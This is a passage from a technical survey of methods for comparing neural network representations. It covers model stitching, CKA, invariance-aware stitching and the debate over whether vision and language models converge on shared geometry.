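Direct matching does worse because least squares penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction. It will therefore leave a small error in a direction that affects the receiver's output if that avoids a larger error in a direction that doesn't. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the maps to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, task loss matching again did better. They concluded that a principal component's variance doesn't correspond directly to how much useful information it carries, which is also the main objection to CKA's weighting.

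Direct matching tests whether the sender's activations can be mapped onto the receiver's, while task loss matching tests only whether they can be transformed into input that lets the receiver perform the task. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that the second test is too easy to pass.

A failed stitch can also mislead, because training may not find the best map. Csiszárik and colleagues sometimes got stuck with poor maps when they started from random weights, and had more consistent results when they started from the least-squares solution. They also found that stitching worked better in wider networks. Wider networks may be more alike, but their stitching maps also have more weights. In the last stage of their residual network, the map has 4,096 weights at normal width and 65,536 at four times that width. Testing random senders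 of each width would show how much of the improvement comes from the larger map.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of a training failure. They joined two 24-layer vision transformers at layer 2 to classify the contents of satellite images, with DINOv2 (trained on images alone) as the sender and SigLIP2 (trained on images and text) as the receiver. Ordinary task loss training reached only 25.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.7 percent when they first trained the map to reproduce the receiver's final activations and then trained it on the task. Both cases used the same networks and type of map, so the low score came from the training method. This result is a reason for care when using task loss matching to show that two networks are *not* functionally similar, a use Balogh and Jelasity consider suitable.

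At layer 22, the stitched network reached 71.8 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for a linear classifier on the intact receiver. Part of this gain could have come from the map, a small nonlinear network trained on the new task. Mai and colleagues therefore inserted the same kind of map into each intact network and trained it the same way. The stitched networks still did better than both controls, which suggests that the two models hold complementary information. When the task is new to both networks, a receiver with its own trained map is a fairer baseline than one without a map.

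Researchers have also begun to use linear maps between language models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) studies such maps for late-stage representations and reports CKA scores of 0.595 to 0.881 between text embeddings from different vendors.

### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues measured both CKA and the stitching penalty on the same pair of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained on labels and one with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, and was lower than between two supervised networks with different seeds. But the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points, in the same range as for the two supervised networks. Stitching worked whichever network supplied the early layers.

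The disagreement shows that much of what lowers CKA doesn't matter for sorting these images into ten classes. For example, irrelevant noise in one network lowers CKA, but a stitching map can discard it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SimCLR and supervised representations "differ only superficially". That is true for this task, but the directions in which they differ might matter for another task, such as judging the pose of an animal.

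CKA and stitching disagreed more when the amount of training data varied. CKA between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0, yet the layers trained on 25,000 images improved a weaker receiver. The comparison is not exact, because the receiver in that stitching experiment was trained on 10,000 images, not 5,000. CKA is also symmetric, so unlike stitching, it cannot show which network has the more useful layers.

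Csiszárik and colleagues compared the map's output with the activations that the receiver normally gets. As they trained a map on the task, the stitched network improved but CKA between the two sets of activations fell. They then stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, the average CKA after stitching two separately trained residual networks was 0.92. A receiver can therefore work well with activations whose geometry differs considerably from that of its normal input.

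Stitching can also expose a difference that CKA misses. In an earlier example, a network that computes an easy and a hard feature had a CKA of 0.98 with a second network that computes only the easy one. If the second network's activations don't contain the hard feature in a form the stitching map can use, stitching them into the first network would reduce its accuracy on the hard feature to chance.

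However, CKA is better than task loss matching at finding corresponding layers. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues on ten residual networks. CKA picked the right layer 96 percent of the time and task loss matching 35 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Several of the sender's layers may contain enough information for the receiver to work, so the layer with the lowest penalty need not be the corresponding one.

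### When alignment guarantees a good stitch

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, proved that one kind of alignment between representations limits the stitching error. Let E be the mean squared error that remains after the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's. Let R be the expected squared error on the task. Their bound can be written as

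$$\sqrt{R_{\text{stitched}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{R_{\text{receiver}}}+\kappa\sqrt{E}.$$

If the input to the receiver's late layers moves by some distance, their output moves by at most κ times that distance. The proof starts with the map from direct matching, whose output has a root-mean-square distance of √E from the receiver's usual activations. The late layers can magnify this distance by at most a factor of κ, so the final error grows by at most κ√E. The best map for the task does at least as well.

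The theorem requires a linear map, a squared-error loss and late layers with a finite κ. Insulla and colleagues note that a similar result holds for nonlinear maps if E is the smallest error that any allowed map can achieve. The bound doesn't directly cover classification accuracy. It can also be too loose to help when many layers follow the join, because κ can grow with every layer, as the error bound of Yamins and Nayebi does. Mai and colleagues saw errors grow across layers in practice. Their directly matched maps had very small errors at the join but much larger errors in the final activations, especially when the join was early.

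The alignment in the theorem is also not CKA. In terms of the principal components of the centred activations,

$$E=\frac1n\sum_j \mu_j\Bigl(1-\sum_i\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2\Bigr),$$

where the μ's and v's belong to the receiver and the u's to the sender. Only the receiver's variance counts, while CKA weights each overlap by the variance in both networks. For networks A and B, E is zero and the theorem guarantees a perfect stitch, although CKA is 0.22. In the ten-direction example, CKA is 0.92, yet the map can't predict 9/19 of the receiver's variance, or 47 percent, so the theorem guarantees much less. A CKA of exactly 1 does make E zero, but a merely high CKA can leave a large error in directions that the receiver uses.

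Insulla and colleagues acknowledge that a good stitch doesn't imply good alignment. The directions in the receiver's representation that can't be predicted from the other model's may not affect the receiver's output, and a map trained on the task can succeed where direct matching fails.

They also prove that when the rest of the receiver is linear, as when the networks join just before the output layer, the stitched network's error is that of the best linear classifier on the sender's activations, whatever the receiver has learned. This holds as long as the receiver's output layer doesn't restrict the possible outputs. A linear map followed by a linear layer is another linear layer, so training the map is then the same as training a linear probe on the sender. A low penalty at this point shows that the sender can do the task, but is no evidence that the two networks represent anything alike.

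### What a successful stitch establishes

A low penalty shows that the sender's activations contain enough information for the receiver to do this task, in a form that a simple map can extract. It doesn't show that they contain everything the receiver's early layers did, or that the sender's late layers use the information in the same way as the receiver's.

Suppose a third network, C, has a single unit that outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, regardless of brightness. If B's late layers only have to classify the animal, a map can copy C's value to B's animal unit and set the brightness unit to zero. The stitched network then makes no mistakes, even though C lacks half of the information in B's representation and the CKA between the two is only 0.11. If B's late layers also have to classify the brightness, the stitched network does no better than chance on that part, so it gets both answers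 right only half the time. The same pair of sender and receiver layers can therefore pass one stitching test and fail another, depending on how much information the task requires.

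## When stitching succeeds without shared representations

If the task is to sort images into ten classes, the map only has to send each class to a region of the receiver's activation space where the remaining layers give the right answer. Training on task loss doesn't require the map's output to resemble the activations that the receiver normally gets. Any sender whose classes already form separate clusters can therefore be stitched successfully, whichever features it used to separate them.

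### Distant layers that fit together

Bansal and colleagues stitched together only layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, each to more than 90 percent accuracy, and stitched every block of each network into every block of the others.

A sender's layer worked in almost any receiver layer at the same or a smaller relative depth, often with close to 90 percent accuracy, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only one or two counterparts. They could even feed the output of a sender's last block into one of the receiver's first blocks, which is odd if late layers discard the fine detail that early layers pass on. Stitching mostly worked badly with untrained networks, except at early layers, so the stitching map alone doesn't explain the high accuracy.

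Hernandez and colleagues saw two possible explanations: late layers might keep more detail than people assume, or the map might produce unusual activations that still lead to the right class, which they called the hacking hypothesis. To test for hacking, they measured how far the map's output was from the receiver's normal activations. The distance was usually larger for maps trained on the task than for maps trained to match the activations, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they left the question open.

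Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence for hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell the layer's normal activations from those that unrelated images produce. In stitched networks that were still accurate, the detectors could often completely separate the map's output from normal activations. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started with a map that changed nothing.

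Task loss matching can therefore rate a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself. Within a single residual network, it ranked the layer itself as the best match only 64 percent of the time, and in a small vision transformer, 24 percent of the time. CKA and direct matching ranked the layer itself first every time.

### Stitching random noise into a digit classifier

A small calculation shows how little the sender has to contribute. Suppose we have a digit classifier with 512 units before its output layer, and we replace the sender with a random number generator. For each digit k, the generator draws one vector c_k of 512 random numbers between 0 and 1. We then make thousands of imitation activations for that digit by adding independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each number.

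Let t_k be the receiver's average activation for real images of digit k. We want a linear map M that sends every c_k to t_k. Each of the receiver's units has 512 weights in M and only ten equations to satisfy. Ten random vectors of this length are almost certain to be linearly independent, so an exact solution exists:

$$M=C^\top(CC^\top)^{-1}T,$$

where the rows of C are the ten centres and the rows of T are the ten averages. A noisy vector from cluster k then becomes

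$$(c_k+\varepsilon)M=t_k+\sum_j a_j\,t_j ,$$

where each a_j is a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The receiver gets its own average activation for digit k, plus or minus about 1.5 percent of each of the ten averages. If it classifies every real image of the digit correctly, it also classifies their average correctly, because only a linear layer remains. The small errors matter only if two digits are almost tied. The stitched network is therefore close to perfect, even though no image was involved.

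The calculation also works for all 3,628,800 ways of pairing clusters with digits, so the map can implement any of them. If the sender shared the receiver's representation of digits, only one pairing should work.

### Stitching colours, noise and photographs of other things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran this experiment on trained networks, using maps that are more restricted at earlier layers. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a version of it in which the background colour also indicates the digit. One network learned to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. Others learned to recognise only the colour.

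They stitched the colour networks into the shape network, using images in which colour and shape agree. The intact shape network classified 97.8 percent of these images correctly. Replacing its first layers with those of a network trained only on plain patches of colour raised accuracy to 99.9 percent. By the usual standard, the two networks had compatible representations, even though one uses colour and the other uses shape.

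The digits were visible in the images, so the colour network could still have passed on information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They assigned each colour to a digit, then trained and tested the map on plain patches of colour, using a receiver that had learned from greyscale digits. The stitched network was 100 percent accurate at every layer, compared with 99 percent for the intact receiver on real digits.

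Stitching also worked with noise clusters. At one middle layer, accuracy was 99.7 percent with a noise level of 0.5, compared with 98 percent for the intact receiver on real digits. At a noise level of 1.0, the clusters overlapped more and accuracy fell to 96.0 percent. A researcher could make the stitching penalty positive, negative or zero by adjusting the noise.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted all the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. Accuracy fell when they stitched at early layers, but stitching at later layers succeeded. The map had connected the sender's 7 to the receiver's 8, as the calculation predicts.

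The researchers then moved to larger networks. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures force a network to rely more on shape. Another recognised ten bird species from images of their recorded songs. In the birdsong experiment, the map had to turn photographs from ten ImageNet classes into activations that the receiver would label as the ten bird species. For the noise experiment, they generated 1,000 clusters, one per ImageNet class.

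| Sender and receiver | Accuracy, joined before block 1 (%) | Before block 3 (%) | Before block 5 (%) | Before output layer (%) | Intact receiver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Noise clusters into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

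The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it gives the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds, because the stitched network beats the intact receiver only when the two networks are joined just before the output layer. Insulla and colleagues proved that training a linear map there is the same as training a linear classifier on the sender. The 88.4 percent therefore measures how well an ImageNet network separates ten of its own classes, and the birdsong network contributes almost nothing. The noise result is harder to dismiss because it also holds when the networks are joined before block 3, with several nonlinear layers still to follow.

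The low scores in the table show that not everything can be stitched. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Stylized sender failed because it didn't separate its classes well enough. They trained the maps briefly and without tuning, so some of the failures at early layers might disappear with more training.

Bansal and colleagues designed stitching for networks that solve the same task on the same images. The experiments with plain patches, noise and birdsong change the task, which is a fair objection to them. The objection doesn't apply to the colour and shape networks on images where both features indicate the digit, because that experiment followed the standard procedure.

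A comparison with untrained senders would have revealed some of the false matches. With the one greyscale receiver that Smith and colleagues checked, an untrained sender also reached 100 percent on plain patches of colour. But the comparison wouldn't have revealed the false match between the colour and shape networks, because the colour senders did better than untrained ones.

The experiments also cast doubt on using stitching to decide which network has better layers. Layers from the network trained on plain patches raised the shape network's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 percent, but layers from the shape network raised the plain-patch network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 percent, so by this test each network has better layers than the other. Stitching the shape network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5 percent, which suggests that the stitching map had learned something from the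 images in which colour indicates the digit.

The problem also arises in networks that aren't classifiers. Smith and colleagues took two networks that compress and reconstruct images, one for clothing and one for digits, and connected the encoder of the first to the decoder of the second. After training, the stitched network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

### Matching the receiver's activations

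Direct matching seems to remove the problem because it trains the map to reproduce the receiver's normal activations. Balogh and Jelasity found that when direct matching gave high accuracy, their detectors couldn't distinguish the map's output from normal activations. They also repeated Ding and colleagues' deletion and seed tests on image classifiers. When they deleted principal components, the accuracy of directly matched networks had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss in probe accuracy, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

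Direct matching did less well at finding corresponding layers in vision transformers trained from different random seeds. It picked the right layer 12 percent of the time when layers were scored by the stitched network's accuracy, compared with 8 percent for guessing. When they were scored by how closely their activations matched, it was right 25 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for CKA.

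It also doesn't solve the problem of noise clusters. Suppose we pair each imitation activation with a random image of the same digit and fit the map by least squares. The noise contains no information about how one 7 differs from another, so the best-fitting map outputs the average activation for a 7. This map is almost exactly the M from the calculation, and the stitched network is again nearly perfect.

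The remaining error is more informative than the accuracy because, when the sender is noise, it includes all the variation among images of the same digit, which accuracy doesn't measure. But if training has squeezed each class in the receiver into a tight cluster, that variation is small, and so is the error. In that case, CKA could also be close to 1 if the receiver's classes are about equally far apart, as the random centres are.

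Direct matching can also be too strict, as Csiszárik and colleagues' results showed. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe a compromise called functional latent alignment. It trains the map so that the stitched network's activations match the receiver's both at the join and at later layers, up to the last one before the output:

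$$\min_s\;\sum_{l} w_l\,\frac{\|h_l(x)-g_l(x)\|}{\|g_l(x)\|},$$

averaged over the training images x. Here h_l and g_l are the activations of the stitched network and the intact receiver at layer l, and the weights w_l are normally equal. An error at the join that later layers cancel costs less than one that spreads through the network.

Stitching can still show high similarity between networks that use different features. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of an added pixel pattern indicated the class, then stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary images. Stitching layers trained with task loss, direct matching and functional latent alignment all gave high similarity in deep layers. All three methods align the networks only on the training images, where the pattern and the object always indicate the same class.

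### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore added a test to find what in an image doesn't affect the sender. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until the resulting image x′ produces almost the same activation in the sender as x. If a network responds only to the coloured pattern, for example, a picture of a cat and a patch of noise with the same pattern may produce almost the same activation.

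They then train the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's response to x′ as the target. Since the sender's activations f(x) and f(x′) are nearly equal, whatever the map learns to output for x′, it will also output for x. If the receiver responds to x′ as noise and to x as a cat, the stitched network will fail when tested on ordinary images. They call this method invariance-aware stitching.

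The method needs targets that depend on the receiver. If the targets are the correct labels, x′ would still count as a cat, and scores with these targets were about as high as in ordinary stitching. Agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance when the targets were the receiver's activations or predicted probabilities. It fell less sharply for a self-supervised sender, and least sharply for one that differed from the receiver only in its random seed.

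The researchers also tested whether a map uses clues that neither network has learned. They joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to one trained on CIFAR-10, and added class-specific pixel patterns only to the images used for stitching. They measured the stitched network's agreement with the intact receiver on test images with the right patterns, then subtracted its agreement when the patterns were swapped between classes. A large difference meant that the map had learned to use the patterns. This happened with every version of ordinary stitching, including direct matching. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced the difference, often to nearly zero, although some remained in transformers when the map learned from the receiver's predicted probabilities.

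A third experiment concerned adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity had reported earlier that networks trained this way are functionally similar to ordinary ones, but invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences. Two adversarially trained networks agreed with each other more than any other combination did, which ordinary stitching had not shown clearly.

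The new test may be too strict. The artificial images look nothing like photographs, so two networks could get a low score by disagreeing about them even if they use the same features on every real image. A low score can also result from failed training. On larger images, stitching a vision transformer to itself gave poor agreement when the target was the receiver's predicted probabilities, although a map that changes nothing would have given perfect agreement. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers and acknowledge that no independent measure of functional similarity exists to check their scores against.

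### Stitching in both directions

Another proposal is to require stitching to work in both directions, with each network supplying early layers to the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that two representations contain the same information about a task exactly when each can be stitched perfectly into the other. The proof assumes unrestricted stitching maps and late layers that make the best possible use of their input. The practical version restricts the maps and scores each direction by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by that of the network supplying the late layers. It then takes the lower of the two scores.

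Testing both directions reveals cases where one representation contains more information than the other. A network's later layers, for example, turn its early activations into late ones, but the reverse may be impossible if those layers have discarded information. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the scores in the two directions were often similar, but many differed considerably. The late-to-early matches of Hernandez and colleagues cover only one direction, and stitching in the other direction mostly failed.

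However, the colour and shape networks pass in both directions. When the shape network supplied the early layers, the colour network was still right 100 percent of the time. This agrees with the theorem, because colour and shape carry the same information about the label when they always occur together. Two-way stitching can show that two networks are equally useful for a task, but not that they use the same evidence.

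The task also affects the score. The paper tested the same representations on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on the 20 broader groups that contain them. Scores were almost always higher for the broader groups, which makes the finer task the stricter test. But more classes alone can't rule out false matches, since Smith and colleagues stitched 1,000 noise clusters into an ImageNet network.

### Swapping part of an activation

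Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation at the join. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that should encode a particular quantity, then checks whether behaviour changes as expected. In one task, a network sees a series of symbols and must produce the same number of responses. Suppose one network has seen five symbols and another has seen two. If both encode the count in a compatible way, moving the count from the first network into the second should make the second produce five responses.

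The method learns a rotation Q for each network, sometimes with a change of scale, that gathers the relevant information into a few dimensions. A mask D, with ones for those dimensions and zeros elsewhere, selects what to swap:

$$h_{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\bigl((I-D)\,Q_B h_B+D\,Q_A h_A\bigr).$$

Here h_A and h_B are activations from networks A and B on different inputs. The method makes swaps between the networks in both directions and within each network. The swaps within a network matter because a stitching map can rely on information that the sender carries but never uses, such as the background colour in a network that classifies by shape. A swap within the sender succeeds only if the selected dimensions control the sender's own behaviour.

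Grant reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. He also found a mismatch between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to be toxic or nontoxic. Researchers often can't insert new activity into brains, so for comparisons with them he adds a training objective that uses recorded activity as the target.

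A successful swap supports only the claim that a particular quantity has the same effect in both networks. The researcher has to choose the quantity and know how swapping it should change behaviour. If the quantity is the predicted class, the test could still pass for the colour and shape networks, because each has late activations that determine its answer. To tell the networks apart, the researcher would have to swap colour and shape separately, on images where the two indicate different classes.

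### Which ordinary stitching results still count

Successful stitching in late layers is mainly evidence that the networks share labels. A good classifier has usually separated its classes by then, and noise clusters show that this separation can be enough for stitching to succeed. This applies to many of the low late-layer penalties that Bansal and colleagues reported, including those between networks trained on separate sets of images. Success in the earliest layers is also weak evidence of shared representations, because untrained senders often succeed there.

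The best evidence of shared representation comes from the middle layers of image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. Untrained senders do much worse at later joins, and direct matching, which can produce outputs that closely resemble the receiver's normal activations, also works fairly well at many layers. But these networks share an architecture, a dataset and a set of labels, so their agreement is far from the convergence of unlike systems that the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

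The low penalties for self-supervised senders are stronger evidence of convergence on categories than a match between two networks trained on the same labels, because the senders learned without labels. But the map was trained with labels, and the networks may have used different features to reach the same categories. The lower agreement for a self-supervised sender under invariance-aware stitching gives some reason to suspect they did.

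Bansal and colleagues found improvements from more data or greater width. Those improvements would need to be larger than what a receiver gains from its own trained map, the control that Mai and colleagues used, before they could show that better networks have better versions of the same representation. The shape network gained 1.7 percentage points from such a map alone.

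## Whether the overall geometry of vision and language models converges

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers networks that differ in both training data and kind of input, such as a vision model and a language model. Stitching can join such networks. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single linear map carried a vision model's activations into a language model, which could then caption the images. But a map trained on captions can succeed even if the two models don't share representations, just as Smith and colleagues could stitch patches of colour into a digit classifier. Most of the debate has therefore been about geometry.

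In the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, two learners' Gram matrices differ only by an additive constant. This constant doesn't affect distances, and centring removes it, so the learners' CKA would be exactly 1. Real networks may never get that far, but if the hypothesis is right, their full tables of distances should become more alike as the networks improve, not just their lists of nearest neighbours.

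### Comparing pictures with captions

A language model can't take a photograph as input, so Huh and colleagues gave the vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language model their captions. Row i of one matrix then represents an image and row i of the other represents its caption, so the usual metrics apply.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were all vision transformers, trained in different ways. Some learned to classify images, some to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE), some to produce useful features without labels (DINOv2), and some to match images with captions (CLIP). The rest were CLIP models fine-tuned to classify images.

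To get one vector per input, the researchers averaged each language model layer's outputs over the caption's tokens and took each vision layer's class token, an extra token that summarises the image. They cut off values above the 95th percentile, because transformers produce extreme activations, and scaled every vector to unit length. They then computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. When they used a caption's last token instead of the average, they found no strong sign of alignment.

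Huh and colleagues measured language ability by how well a model predicts text from the web. Alignment with vision models rose roughly linearly with this ability, and better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP models scored highest, as expected from their training on captions, and fine-tuning them on image labels lowered their scores. At the top score of 0.16, an image and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

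Longer captions also raised the scores, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a caption can match an image only to the extent that it describes the image. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because larger language models tend to do better on all of these measures.

In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Architecture could explain part of this result. Only 17 of the models were transformers, while 60 were residual networks trained on various datasets, many of them synthetic, and one was untrained. If the transformers were mostly among the better models, those models would resemble each other partly because they share a design.

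All of these results concern neighbours. Because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, Huh and colleagues also built a hybrid metric that applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both networks. When k covers the whole dataset, the hybrid is ordinary CKA. The rise in similarity with model ability became clearer as k got smaller.

One of their experiments does compare whole tables of distances, though only for 20 colours. They derived one table from how often colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of sentences such as "This color is red". After they rotated and scaled the resulting colour layouts to fit a map of human colour perception, the layouts looked roughly alike. However, the photograph table came from counting pixels, not from a vision network. The experiment therefore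 supports the idea that pictures and text contain similar statistics about colour, but it doesn't test whether two networks converge.

### The retest with calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues repeated the cross-modal experiment with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each pairing, they calibrated the highest score over layer pairs by shuffling the captions. Layer widths ranged from about 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. At 8 times, even unrelated Gaussian layers have a CKA of 0.89.

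For each metric, they correlated the pairs' scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' ranking by ability. For the slower metrics, they used only the 48 pairs that included DINOv2 models.

| Metric | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
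| Linear CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes distance | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The second row for linear CKA uses the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA on centred data. With this row, linear CKA and Procrustes distance can be compared fairly on the same 48 pairs, where both metrics lost most of their trend.

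Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA does not systematically increase with ability. But the correlation of 0.45 may reflect a real increase. It is hard to tell how much of it is noise, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models and so are far from independent.

The high correlation before calibration can be consistent with the "very weak trend" that Huh and colleagues saw in CKA, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. A CKA that rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 could correlate strongly with ability. Huh and colleagues based their main claim on mutual kNN, which kept its trend in the retest. The retest mostly weakens a claim about global geometry that is part of their hypothesis but that they did not test in their main experiment.

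Calibration removed the trend in the global metrics, but not the similarity. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both global and local metrics, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. So the overall geometry of captions in a language model has something in common with that of images in a vision model. The dispute is over whether this similarity increases as models improve.

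The results were similar for videos and their captions. Calibrated CKA didn't rise with the language model's ability, but mutual kNN did if the video model was large enough.

### Do the models agree on distances?

Gröger and colleagues infer from this contrast that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They present it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. This is true if the geometry matches exactly, but a high similarity score does not guarantee shared neighbours. In the earlier example with dogs and cars, CKA was 0.92 although the networks shared hardly more neighbours than expected by chance.

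Their evidence about distances comes partly from RBF CKA, which they computed with several values of the bandwidth σ:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a small σ, only very close inputs count as similar, so the metric should detect whether two networks agree on the exact distances between neighbours. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were close to 0 and mostly not significant. At σ = 0.5, calibrated scores rose with model ability, then levelled off and fell slightly for the largest models. At larger values of σ, calibrated scores stayed significant but also levelled off.

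The result at σ = 0.1 is probably weak evidence about whether the networks agree on distances, because the kernel may have removed almost all information about them. If an input's nearest neighbour is five bandwidths away, the kernel gives the pair a similarity of about 0.000004. Each network's similarity table then has ones on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else. Any two such tables match almost perfectly, which would explain the high raw scores. Shuffling the inputs hardly changes the tables, which would explain why no similarity remains after calibration.

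### Separating scale from distance

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the comparison between mutual kNN and CKA changes two things at once. Mutual kNN is local and considers only which inputs are related. CKA is global and also depends on how far apart they are. If one rises and the other doesn't, either difference could be responsible. They therefore compared four metrics:

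| | Which inputs are related | Whether their distances also match |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Mutual kNN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Across the dataset | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest, linking a pair only if no chain of links joins it yet. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. If the networks are unrelated, the expected overlap is 2/n for n inputs, or about 0.002 for 1,024.

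You et al. used the same 204 model pairs and calibration as Gröger et al. Spanning-tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with the size of the language model, as mutual kNN did. The two metrics ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations across the whole dataset, not only within neighbourhoods.

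For the versions that take distance into account, they first divided all distances in a network by the 90th percentile, so that the overall scale didn't matter. A neighbour or link that both networks share then counts for

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where the two D's are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. The next table shows the weight of a link that is 10 percent longer in one network than in the other, and how much of the average score remained across the 204 pairs.

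| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Mutual kNN score kept (%) | Spanning-tree score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

You and colleagues acknowledge that scores must fall as τ shrinks. They put more weight on the trend, which flattened as the requirement became stricter, both locally and across the dataset. Statistical tests within model families confirmed the flattening. The pattern was similar when they replaced straight-line distance with a distance that adapts to the local spread of the data, and when they compared videos with text.

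The numbers are weaker evidence against convergence on distances than they look. All three mutual kNN numbers are roughly what we would expect if the mismatches in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16. The networks' distances to a shared neighbour would then differ by about 17 percent on average. That could be good agreement or no agreement at all, because in high-dimensional spaces most inputs can have their nearest neighbours at similar distances. Testing this would require shuffling the distances among the shared neighbour pairs and checking whether the mismatch grows, as it should if the networks' distances do agree.

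The calibration in this study shuffles the inputs, which destroys the shared neighbours along with their distances. Real pairs of models share far more neighbours than shuffled ones, so they could beat the baseline even if their distances matched only by coincidence. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, 89.7 percent of pairs remained significant for mutual kNN and 40.2 percent for the spanning tree. The tree has only 1,023 links, while the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries, so the tree offers fewer chances for a near-exact match. This could explain the gap even if distances don't agree better locally.

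The flattened trend may have a similar cause. With a strict τ, the score depends on the few links whose lengths happen to match almost exactly, and random variation in so few links could hide a trend.

### How global is a spanning tree?

Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the claim that spanning trees reveal global convergence. They prove that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The tree is built by considering links from shortest to longest, and this link is the shortest one that touches the input. The input therefore has no other links when this one is considered, so the tree must include it.

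Links between an input and its nearest neighbour make up at least half of the tree, even though two inputs that are each other's nearest neighbour share a single link. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 88 percent of those that two trees had in common. Spanning-tree overlap is therefore largely mutual kNN with k = 1, which would also explain the rank correlation of 0.968. There were more of the other shared links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

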